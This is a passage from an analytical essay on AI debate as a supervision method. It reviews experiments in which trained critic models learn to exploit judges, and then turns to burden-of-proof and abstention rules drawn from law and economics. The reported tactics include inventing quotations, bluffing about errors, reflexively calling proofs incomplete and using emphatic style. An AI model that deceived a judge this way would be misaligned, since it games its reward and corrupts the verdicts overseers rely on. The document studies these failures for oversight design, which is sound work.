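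Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep the debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. Slower training cannot easily explain the higher peak, but it makes the curves harder to compare step by step.

The judge also remained more reliable with a critic than without one. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong solutions and rejects *d*, the coefficient is

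(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The coefficient equals 1 if every verdict is right and is close to 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. It is a sensible summary, but it combines false rejections and false acceptances in one number. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that rejects 15 correct solutions and accepts 5 wrong ones scores 0.54, the same as a judge that rejects 4 correct solutions and accepts 12 wrong ones, even though the critic has blocked almost four times as many correct solutions in the first case.

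### What the critic did there

Early in training, the DeepMind critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so late in training. By then it relied on two kinds of critique. One pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these critiques convinced the judge. The other quibbled over the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

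The nitpicking seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but a quibble that won just one vote still earned 0.125, while conceding would usually earn nothing.

Kenton and colleagues had tried to prevent this with instructions. In their usual prompt, they called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure. But training rewarded the critic for doing the opposite, and the critic learned to do so. In one run, they used a different prompt, which said "Do not suggest that the solution is correct" if the critic could not find an error. Because mistakes are hard to isolate and the critic might have missed one, it was to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed attention. Critics trained with the two prompts ended up behaving the same way.

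A separate test makes it less likely that the critic objected to correct solutions because it could not recognise them. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the same kind of model for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. It had more trouble, and improved only slowly, when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. The ordinary debate gave the model little reason to tell the judge whether a solution was right.

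Two transcripts show how much a debate's outcome depends on what the judge can check. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic objected that the solution relied on a value that could never occur, because an equation that needed three real roots would then have only one. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and correctly ruled against the proposer.

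The second problem asked for every number *x* that would make three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic complained that the proposer had treated a zero first term inconsistently and had not proved that there were no other answers. This sounds much like the successful objection, but the judge redid the calculation and found that the proposer had handled the zero case properly and that the equation had only two solutions. The judge in the payment dispute cannot check the critic's objections by redoing a calculation.

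### Weaker judges and longer critiques

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mostly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs", such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but it was easily swayed.

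Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped considerably when the judge was weakened. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained without a rebuttal. In one of these debates, the critic claimed no error and only urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative and what followed from it. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in its favour. But the proposer also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic in its rebuttals. In early trials with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

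In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, even with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

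Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic trained this way will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They acknowledge that a word limit is a crude restraint, because it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. For example, to explain how two servers could charge a customer twice, an honest critic might need to describe the lock, the timing of the retry and the state of each server, and could run out of words. An unexplained doubt such as "The lock may expire early" would fit within even a tight limit.

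### Critics that nobody trained to win

Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that were free to agree with the proposer, and these critics behaved quite differently. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than when the proposer defended its answer alone, while its rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and seldom made up objections to right ones.

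Elasky and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the comparison with DeepMind's critic is loose. The freedom to agree probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the "Honest Broker" critic also had it and often agreed at the start of training. The change within that experiment suggests that permission to agree helps only as long as the reward does not penalize agreement.

Judges varied as much as critics. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts. In the other two pairings, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise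 the critic's disagreement when it should have tested it. A trained critic could probably exploit such a judge easily, although Elasky and colleagues did not try this.

Small AI judges can do badly even when the debaters haven't been trained to exploit them. Carro and colleagues tested three small open models as judges without steering their initial beliefs, and all three became less accurate after reading debates. The drop was statistically significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and not for Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that the Qwen critic learned to exploit. The human judges in the same study became more accurate, but they faced the same untrained debaters, so their results are weak evidence of how people would handle a critic trained on thousands of verdicts.

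Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of making that critic better at winning. Its researchers used "best-of-*n*" selection in place of training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each critique and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. To imitate a stronger critic, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that lowered this estimate the most, as if the critic had written ten and submitted the best one. They selected solutions in a similar way to imitate a proposer trained to win.

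On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy, because it favoured solutions that fooled the judge. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Strengthening the critic made no significant further difference to accuracy in any of the three kinds of problem tested. If this also holds in training, a designer could get most of the benefit of debate without rewarding a critic for winning.

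In DeepMind's preliminary trials, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the proposer did about as well as no critic or worse. The difference probably arises because a proposer in training can adapt to a fixed critic over many problems, while best-of-*n* selection starts afresh on each one. For the same reason, selection cannot teach a critic a habit that works on every problem, such as calling every proof incomplete, which is the kind of habit the trained critics acquired. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment recognise this limit of their method.

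Every critic was "forbidden from conceding" by its prompt, so all the critics objected to everything. They could still be useful because the judge responded to what they said. One wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critic tried the formula on several small networks and decided that it gave the correct answer each time, but still insisted that it was almost certainly wrong in general. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic said that for a network with a centre and two outer points, the formula gave 6 steps when the correct answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

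The critic was right that the formula fails for that network, but it miscalculated the correct answer, which is 5. Starting from the centre, the walker needs one step to reach an outer point and one to return. It then has an even chance of choosing the unvisited point, and each wrong choice adds two steps, so it needs three more on average. The judge answered in a single word without reasoning first, so it could not check the figure, and a false counterexample to a correct program might have convinced it just as easily.

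The advice that judges should prefer specific objections to vague ones works only if someone tests those objections. A critic can easily claim to have reproduced a double charge, although an actual reproduction would be hard to fake.

### Style and content

The trained critics persuaded through both style and content. Kenton and colleagues report that DeepMind's critic wrote in capitals and announced a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A designer could remove this style by having another model rewrite every speech in neutral prose before the judge sees it. The critics also made false claims and demanded more proof, which an accurate rewrite would preserve.

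| What the critic does | After a neutral rewrite | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses capitals, bold type and words like "irrefutable" | Only the claim that there is a flaw remains | Asking the critic where the flaw is |
| Invents a quotation from the solution | The invented quotation remains | Comparing it with the solution |
| Complains that the problem is ambiguous | The complaint remains | Checking whether the other reading changes the answer |
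| Says that the proof is incomplete | The demand for more proof remains | Deciding in advance how much proof is enough |

Neutral prose might even help a dishonest critic. A judge may learn to distrust heated language, and an empty objection looks more credible once an editor has made its tone neutral. The DeepMind judge already had instructions to "ignore persuasive language" and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. When critiques were short and it had time to reason, it mostly avoided being misled. The weakened judge had a similar warning but still accepted flaws the critic had invented.

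A program could catch the invented quotations by searching the solution for them. The complaint about incomplete proofs is the hardest item in the table to deal with, partly because it is often true, since few solutions to competition problems justify every step. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers counted a solution as correct if it reached the right final answer. A critic could therefore describe a gap in the reasoning accurately, exaggerate by treating it as a reason to reject the answer, and cause what the researchers counted as a false rejection.

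The DeepMind judge was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. That should make complaints about missing steps less effective, and it may be one reason the critic did not win more often. But Kenton and colleagues point out that even if the critic finds a real error in the reasoning, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out. Part of debate's appeal was that the judge would only need to check one small step.

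### Does it matter if the critic is dishonest?

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind think a critic's lying need not matter much, because they keep only the proposer's first answer when they put the model to use and discard the rest of the debate. Their blog post compares the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, though a prosecutor might be a closer comparison. In their view, the debate still works as it should when the critic lies, as long as the pressure produces a better proposer.

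Their results support this view. In the most striking test, they told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems properly, because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy. The proposer in the Qwen experiment also improved while the judge rejected more and more of its correct solutions.

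However, a bad enough critic does harm the proposer. In the runs without word limits, the critic won nearly every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. As in the earlier calculation, a proposer can learn from a harsh judge only while correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. Training rewards the critic for removing that difference, and a designer without an answer key would have trouble noticing when it was about to disappear.

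DeepMind's argument also applies only if nobody uses the verdict. A team that trains a programmer model through debate can discard the verdicts afterwards, but a team that uses debate to decide whether to ship the payment change needs them. For the second team, a critic that gets correct solutions rejected is a bad reviewer, however much it once taught the proposer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that somebody who wants to catch bad behaviour after training could first train models for debate and then sometimes run the full debate on their work. The critic's habits would then matter again.

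A further worry is that training the critic to win could make the proposer more deceptive too. In the DeepMind experiment, one model played both roles, so the network that learned to invent quotations as a critic also gives answers as a proposer. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent "emergent misalignment", where rewarding a model for misconduct in one setting makes it behave badly in others. But rewarding the critic's bluffs seems to risk causing it. The proposer's solutions showed no obvious sign of this, and they lacked the tricks that the proposer without a critic had learned. However, the experiment mainly measured whether the final answer was right, and a model can be good at mathematics and still have become more willing to deceive.

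Competition problems may also make the method look better than it is, because each has one right answer and the proposer's safest course is to find it. On an open-ended task the proposer has more choice, and a proposer that expects a relentless critic might choose the payment design that is easiest to defend over the one that works best. Sometimes that would be an improvement, since a design that people can check has advantages, but a proposer could also learn to promise very little.

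Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's exploitation of the judge as one of the main drawbacks they want to fix, and they admit that limiting the critic may hide real flaws. Their interpretation seems reasonable for training on problems where the judge can check a good part of what the critic says. It is much less reassuring for questions the judge cannot settle, where manufactured doubt is most useful.

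### Whether the default was the cause

None of these studies isolated the effect of the default verdict on what the critics learned, because nobody trained the same critic twice, once with unsettled cases decided for the critic and once with them decided for the proposer. The experiments varied the judge, the number of turns, the prompts and the length of the critiques, and several of these clearly mattered. The Qwen judge could also give a third verdict, and the DeepMind team briefly tried allowing draws.

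The reward alone is enough to explain why the critics stopped conceding, whatever the default verdict in an unresolved debate. The default affects which objections succeed. "This is not a complete proof" can be enough to win if the judge rejects any claim that remains in doubt, but it should fail if the critic has to show an actual error.

To test this, researchers could train two critics from the same model, on the same problems and with the same judge, changing only the instruction about unsettled cases. They would then count the correct solutions each critic blocked and sort the objections by type. The critic that has to show an error should make fewer vague demands for proof, but it might also invent more quotations and counterexamples, as the DeepMind critic did once it had a judge that would accept them.

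## Deciding which side must prove its case

A debate's designer may be unable to stop a critic from objecting to everything, but can change how much an objection affects the outcome by choosing which side must prove its case and how strong the proof must be.

### What "burden of proof" can mean

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different rules. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, separates how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, which side wins when the court thinks both are equally likely to be right, and how strong the evidence has to be. In the payment dispute, the team could impose the first rule, a burden of production, by refusing to start a debate until the proposer supplies a test report. A proposer who didn't supply one would lose before the critic had spoken. The burden of proof in the narrower sense decides who wins if the dispute stays unresolved,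 and the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be.

Who carries the burden of proof matters more when the standard is high. Suppose the standard is 90%. If the proposer carries the burden, the change ships only if the judge is at least 90% sure that it is safe. If the critic carries it, the change ships unless the judge is at least 90% sure that it is unsafe. The verdict therefore depends on who carries the burden whenever the judge thinks the probability that the change is safe is between 10% and 90%. With a standard of 70%, that range shrinks to 30% to 70%. With a standard of 50%, roughly what American civil courts use, the burden decides only exact ties.

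Philosophers connect the burden of proof with a fallacy called the argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. Walton analyses the two together in *Burden of Proof*. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes a harsher view by Gaskins, who sums up the fallacy as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". He complains that skilful advocates use burdens of proof to direct such arguments at each other.

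A critic who calls a change unsafe because its proposer has not proved it safe argues from ignorance, although the team may still be right not to ship it. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford distinguish between making a decision and forming a belief in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007). A court needs a threshold of proof because it has to make a practical decision. People in a discussion often only want to become more or less confident of something, which requires no threshold. If a judge records "unsafe" instead of "not proved safe", anyone who later uses the verdict as a fact about the change will be misled.

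### How sure the judge should be

The right standard depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the judge's probability that the change is safe, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Shipping costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and not shipping costs *pR*. The team should therefore ship when (1 − *p*)*A* is no greater than *pR*, which means when

*p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *R*).

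If a false acceptance does 9 units of harm and a false rejection does 1, the threshold is 90%. The 70% threshold in the earlier examples would be right if those harms were 7 and 3 units.

Kaplow explains how to count these costs when a tribunal decides whether to allow a future activity, such as when it licenses a nuclear power plant. Blocking an activity loses its benefit whether or not it is harmful, but if it is harmful, blocking it also prevents the harm. If the payment change would earn the shop 1 unit whether or not it caused double charges, and double charges would do 10 units of harm, then *A* is 10 − 1 = 9 and *R* is 1.

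Kaplow points out that high stakes alone do not justify a high standard, because they often make both mistakes worse. A shop ten times as large might face costs of 90 and 10, but the threshold would still be 0.9 because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

Setting a high approval threshold for safety also makes doubt easier to exploit. Suppose the judge starts out 95% sure that a change is safe, which is odds of 19 to 1. If approval requires the judge to be at least 50% sure, the critic needs an objection that the judge considers more than 19 times as likely for an unsafe change as for a safe one. If approval requires 70%, a ratio of just over 8 is enough, and if it requires 90%, just over 2.

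A stricter threshold looks safer but can do more harm when the judge gives vague objections too much weight. Suppose 95 of 100 changes are safe, and the critic raises the same vague objection against all of them. The judge wrongly assumes that the objection is three times as likely to be raised against an unsafe change as against a safe one, so its belief that each change is safe falls from 95% to 86%. Count each false rejection as a loss of 1 and each false acceptance as a loss of 9. Under the 90% standard, nothing ships, and the 95 false rejections add up to a loss of 95. Under a 70% standard, everything ships, and the five false acceptances add up to a loss of 45.

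The formula still gives the right threshold for a judge whose beliefs are accurate. A judge who knew that this critic objects to everything would stay at 95% and ship the changes under either standard. Lowering the threshold would help against this critic but do harm when an honest objection has correctly lowered the judge's confidence to 80%. The average loss would then be 1.8 from shipping and 0.8 from not shipping.

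### A different standard for training

The threshold formula applies when the team uses the verdict to decide whether to ship. Kaplow treats penalties for past conduct as a separate problem, because their main purpose is to influence what people do beforehand. A training reward works more like such a penalty. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers should be as large as possible.

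Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, analyse this problem for a court that cannot observe directly whether a doctor was careful. They look for the rule that most increases a doctor's chance of having to pay if he is careless. Applied to debate, their method chooses which kinds of evidence *x* to accept so as to maximise

the sum of P(*x* | right answer) − P(*x* | wrong answer) over every accepted *x*.

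The judge should therefore accept any evidence that is more common with right answers than with wrong ones, however likely the answer was to be right beforehand. For a judge who starts from even odds, this is a 50% standard. A court following this rule would ignore a doctor's reputation, because rewarding him for it gives him no extra reason to be careful this time.

The two purposes can call for different verdicts on the same debate. In this example, 80% of answers are right, and the judge sorts the evidence for each into three grades:

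| Evidence after the debate | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| Middling | 30% | 20% | 86% |
| Weak | 20% | 70% | 53% |

A team with a 90% standard should ship only the changes with strong evidence. If training also rewarded the proposer only for strong evidence, right answers would win 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Rewarding middling evidence too would raise the difference to 50 points. A designer who, out of caution, applied the shipping standard to training would therefore give the proposer a less clear signal and reward the critic for rejecting more right answers.

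Demougin and Fluet assume that errors cause harm only through their effect on behaviour. That assumption is reasonable if the designer discards the verdicts after training, as DeepMind did, but not if the same verdicts also decide what gets released.

### Putting the burden on the side that knows more

Someone also has to decide which debater carries the burden of proof. Shin studied an arbitrator who must rely on what a plaintiff and a defendant submit to decide how much the defendant owes. The arbitrator does not know exactly how well informed the parties are, so neither one's silence is conclusive. In the equilibria Shin describes, the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule that depends on the quality of each party's information.

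Demougin and Fluet work out the direction of such changes in a model. A patient and a doctor both have some basic evidence, and each may or may not have the rest. They can withhold evidence but not invent it. In a numerical example, one ambiguous file is 1.7 times as likely after careless treatment as after careful treatment if the two parties are equally likely to have the rest. If the doctor has it with probability 0.8 and the patient with probability 0.6, and neither adds anything, the ratio rises to 3.1 and the doctor loses. With those probabilities swapped, the ratio for the same file falls to 0.95 and the patient loses. The burden tends to fall on the better-informed party, although the basic evidence can outweigh this.

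The reasoning is easy to follow in the payment dispute. Suppose one decisive load test exists. The proposer has the result with probability *u* and shows it if it is good, and the critic has it with probability *v* and shows it if it is bad. If the change is safe, the judge sees no result only when the proposer doesn't have it. If the change is unsafe, the judge sees no result only when the critic doesn't have it. When neither side shows a result, the odds that the change is safe become

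odds after = odds before × (1 − *u*) / (1 − *v*).

A judge who starts 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1. If the proposer has the result with probability 0.8 and the critic with probability 0.6, an inconclusive debate lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the change does not ship under a 70% standard. If those probabilities are swapped, so that the critic is better informed, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the change ships.

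If *u* and *v* measure what the debaters actually know, the rule gives the proposer a reason not to run the test, because its silence counts for less when it is less informed. The designer can remove this reason by placing the burden of proof on whoever could easily have run the test. For the expiring lock, this is probably the proposer, who wrote the code. If the dispute is about a traffic pattern that neither debater can reproduce, this principle favours neither side.

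A burden of proof can also lead people to behave in ways that justify it. Suppose a court rules for the patient when the evidence is ambiguous, unless the doctor produces more. Doctors with good evidence will then produce it, so a doctor who produces nothing looks careless, and the court is right to rule against him. If the court instead rules against the patient in such cases, doctors have no reason to produce more evidence, and the court is right not to infer much from their silence. Demougin and Fluet show that both patterns can be stable, even though the first gives doctors better incentives. Telling the court in advance which side carries the burden can bring about the better pattern.

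Alternatively, a judge can announce during the case how it will rule if neither side adds anything. In their model, this also leads to the better pattern. Human judges did something similar in an experiment at New York University (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). After each round, they told the debaters how likely they thought each answer was, and they could say what they still wanted a debater to establish. A judge of the payment debate could say, "I will not ship this unless I see how long the lock lasts." The proposer would then know which of the critic's worries to answer and could stop using turns on the others.

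Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. In his model, hearing the parties is strictly better because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof in a way that extracts more information from them.

### Why similar replies may deserve different weight

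*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) shows that a listener can make fewer mistakes by giving equally good arguments unequal weight. In the paper's model, five facts bear on a decision. Each fact favours one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five, can raise only facts that favour them, and cannot lie. There is time for only two facts in total, so the listener cannot get all 32 possible combinations right.

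| How the debate works | When the listener is persuaded | Expected mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | By any two | 10 |
| One debater presents two facts | By two from {1, 2, 3}, or by 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both present one fact at the same time | By the best rule for this format | 5 |
| One presents a fact and the other replies | By the best rule for this format | 3 |

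Under one rule that produces only three mistakes, the opponent wins only by answering fact 1 with fact 2, fact 2 with 3 or 5, fact 3 with 4, fact 4 with 2 or 5, and fact 5 with 1 or 4.

Suppose the first debater raises fact 3 and the opponent replies with fact 1. Each side has raised one fact, but the listener also learns that fact 4 favours the first debater, because the opponent needed it and would have used it if it could. If the first debater opens with fact 1 and the opponent replies with fact 3, the first debater wins again, because the opponent evidently lacks fact 2. With the same two facts, either side can therefore win, depending on which fact came first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model is sequential and has this kind of inconsistency.

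People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has no bearing on the claim. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. These surveys were informal, and Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more research before relying on them.

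Debate designers can borrow the idea of specifying in advance what counts as an answer. If the proposer shows that the lock survived heavy load, the rules could require the critic to dispute that test or concede it before moving on to server clocks. The judge could then learn something from a critic's change of subject. But the model doesn't establish which replies a real debate should require, and its majority rule doesn't fit a claim such as "No customer will be charged twice", which a single fact can disprove. The model also assumes that debaters know everything, while a real critic may change the subject only because it can't check the load test.

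### Rules a debate designer could choose

A designer has three broad ways to assign the burden:

| Rule | Who can exploit doubt | Which honest debater it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer must prove the answer | The critic, by asking for more proof | A proposer with a right answer that it cannot fully prove |
| The critic must show a specific, checkable error | The proposer, by making errors hard to find | A critic with good reason to worry but no error to point to |
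| A specific objection shifts the burden to the proposer | The critic, by making specific claims that take a long time to answer | A proposer who runs out of turns |

**When the proposer must prove the answer.** For confusing debates, Michael and colleagues suggest falling back on a cautious version of this rule, under which the judge gives a verdict only when one side has positively proved its case. Neither debater can then win a verdict through doubt alone. But if the team treats the lack of a verdict as a reason not to ship, the critic can still block the release by keeping the question open.

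The fallback also discards information. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a claim becomes more credible if a capable opponent fails to refute it. This seems to have helped Michael and colleagues' judges, who answered hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Two people who had read the story defended rival answers and could quote short passages. The judges were right 84% of the time after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. When they questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time, they saw more of the story but were right 74% of the time. A judge who insisted on positive proof would probably need to see much more of the story.

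The DeepMind judge's rule about citations placed a narrower burden on the proposer. A solution failed if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. Kenton and colleagues let the judge decide which results were advanced, so a critic could attack a correct solution by arguing that a familiar theorem was advanced. The rule also fits badly with the judge's main instruction to consider only whether the final answer was correct.

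*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a more exact version, in which a person questions a single AI system. The person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or if time runs out. A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest probability that a false claim would pass, allowing for the person's own mistakes. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most *δ*, whatever answers the system gives.

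Suppose an unsafe payment change would fail a randomly chosen load test at least one time in five, so *q* is 0.8. To keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%, the judge needs 14 passes, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. But every added test gives a safe change another chance to fail. A safe change passes all 14 tests 87% of the time if the proposer has a 1% chance of failing to supply what each test needs, but only 49% of the time if that chance is 5%.

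Rare bugs make this much worse. If an unsafe change would fail only one test in a hundred, the judge needs 299 passes. A proposer who makes a mistake on 1% of tests would then get a safe change accepted only about 5% of the time.

An empty objection cannot lower the score in this scheme, because only the result of a check can change it. But requests for clarification use up the limited rounds, and the claim fails when the rounds run out. If a critic chose the questions, it could block a sound change by repeatedly asking for explanations. Zhang and colleagues' protocol has no critic, but they suggest a safeguard that would also limit one. Some checks follow up on suspicions, while others come at random with a probability fixed beforehand. A designer could also let the critic's questions use up only the critic's own turns.

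*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the default by requiring the critic to show an error. Its benchmark compares AI models on mathematics questions that may be too hard for people to mark. An answer counts as correct unless a critic identifies a specific problem, such as a failed calculation or a counterexample, that a judge can confirm from a small part of the answer. Several AI models judge each criticism, and when they disagree, people decide. The benchmark drops cases that the people cannot resolve.

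Under this rule, a critic gains nothing by saying only that "the lock may expire early", but wins by reproducing a double charge. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer which survives has only withstood the available critics and may still be wrong. A proposer therefore gains from arguments whose flaws nobody can find. An honest critic who recognises a kind of system that usually fails, but cannot say where this one will, loses just as a dishonest critic with no real objection does.

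Marro and colleagues partly address this by letting critics object that an answer is too obscure, provided they point to a missing or unexplained step that prevents the judge from checking it with reasonable effort. This would help an honest critic faced with forty pages about lock timing. But it also again allows a complaint much like the one the Qwen critic learned to make about every solution, that the proof was incomplete. How much a critic can exploit this rule depends on what the judge considers reasonable effort, so it would help to define that with examples before training starts.

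Irving and colleagues propose that exposing one flaw should be enough to win, so that a debate can stay short by following only the most disputed point. A related problem is that this rule can defeat a sound case. A proposer may have five independent reasons to think a change is safe, any four of which would be enough. If the critic exposes a flaw in one, the proposer loses anyway, which gives it an incentive to offer only one reason next time. For evidence that is only probable, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. A proposer who says that a load test catches 80% of bugs would then not lose just because the critic shows that it misses some.

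Under a similar rule, a debater caught in a lie loses automatically. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because honest people also make mistakes. In 8% of the debates that their judges decided wrongly, only about two debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. An automatic penalty would have made the wrong verdict certain in each. Michael and colleagues expect the stricter rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

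**When an objection shifts the burden.** A designer can also let the burden of proof move during the debate. The proposer gives some initial evidence, and the critic then has to make a specific objection, rather than raise a vague doubt, to shift the burden back to the proposer, who has to answer it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this back-and-forth with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement is specific enough that the other side must answer it or lose. A judge who stopped the debate after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so Irving and colleagues want the debate to continue until one debater has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind.

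Michael and colleagues' results suggest that stopping early matters. In a third of the debates that judges decided wrongly, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round in both situations. In the payment debate, this would guarantee the proposer a reply to the objection that turned the judge against the change.

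A critic can exploit this rule by inventing specific objections, as DeepMind's critic did against the weakened judge. It can win by making several that each take the proposer a few turns to refute. The designer could require the critic to support an objection before the burden shifts, for example with a test that shows the lock expiring. That would stop many bluffs, but it would also silence an honest critic who understands the risk but cannot run the test.

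### Chemicals in the European Union

European chemicals law reversed the burden of proof for a whole industry. Under the earlier rules, companies could keep selling about 100,000 chemicals that had been on the market by 1981 while public authorities worked out which ones were dangerous. Missing evidence kept products on sale, as it had with cigarettes. The authorities had selected only 141 of these chemicals for priority assessment.

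The European Union adopted the REACH regulation in 2006. Its article titled "No data, no market" generally requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical per year to register it and supply safety information. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, the deadline for the last of the older chemicals. Reversing the burden of proof produced a great deal of information that companies had previously had little reason to collect or share.

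When a company registers a chemical, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the required information is present, but the regulation excludes data quality from this first check. The agency later examines quality for a selection of registrations. In 2018, it found that 211 of the 286 registrations it had examined lacked important safety information. The agency concentrates on registrations that raise concerns, so the share among all registrations may well be lower. Still, many companies had met the formal requirement and entered or stayed on the market without providing the evidence it was meant to secure.

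REACH reversed the burden of proof only in some cases. Authorities that want to restrict a registered chemical still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, so a company can benefit from doubt at that stage. For chemicals on a special list of the most hazardous, a company needs permission for each use and has to show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

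If a software team required a load-test report before every debate, proposers might learn to submit reports that fill in every field and test very little. The judge would need to hear from a critic who pointed this out, but a rule that admitted only demonstrated errors would exclude the objection because the critic would not have found a bug.

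## Letting the judge abstain, call a draw or score by degree

An unsettled debate still ends with a winner no matter how the designer assigns the burden of proof. The designer could instead let the judge decline to rule, split the reward when that happens, or score the debaters on how accurate their stated probabilities were.

### When a judge should abstain

The standard rule for abstention, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, weighs the risk of a mistake against the price of not deciding. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a correct ruling costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstention has its own cost, which we can call *d*. If the judge gives the more likely answer a probability of *m*, ruling for it costs 1 − *m* on average. The judge should therefore abstain when

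*m* < 1 − *d*.

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the judge rules only when at least 80% sure. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, the judge never abstains, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

The judge does not always need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with an 80% threshold, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same ruling. Small errors do matter close to the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which nobody does in practice. Exact probabilities are even harder to get in a debate, because the debaters are trying to change the judge's probability.

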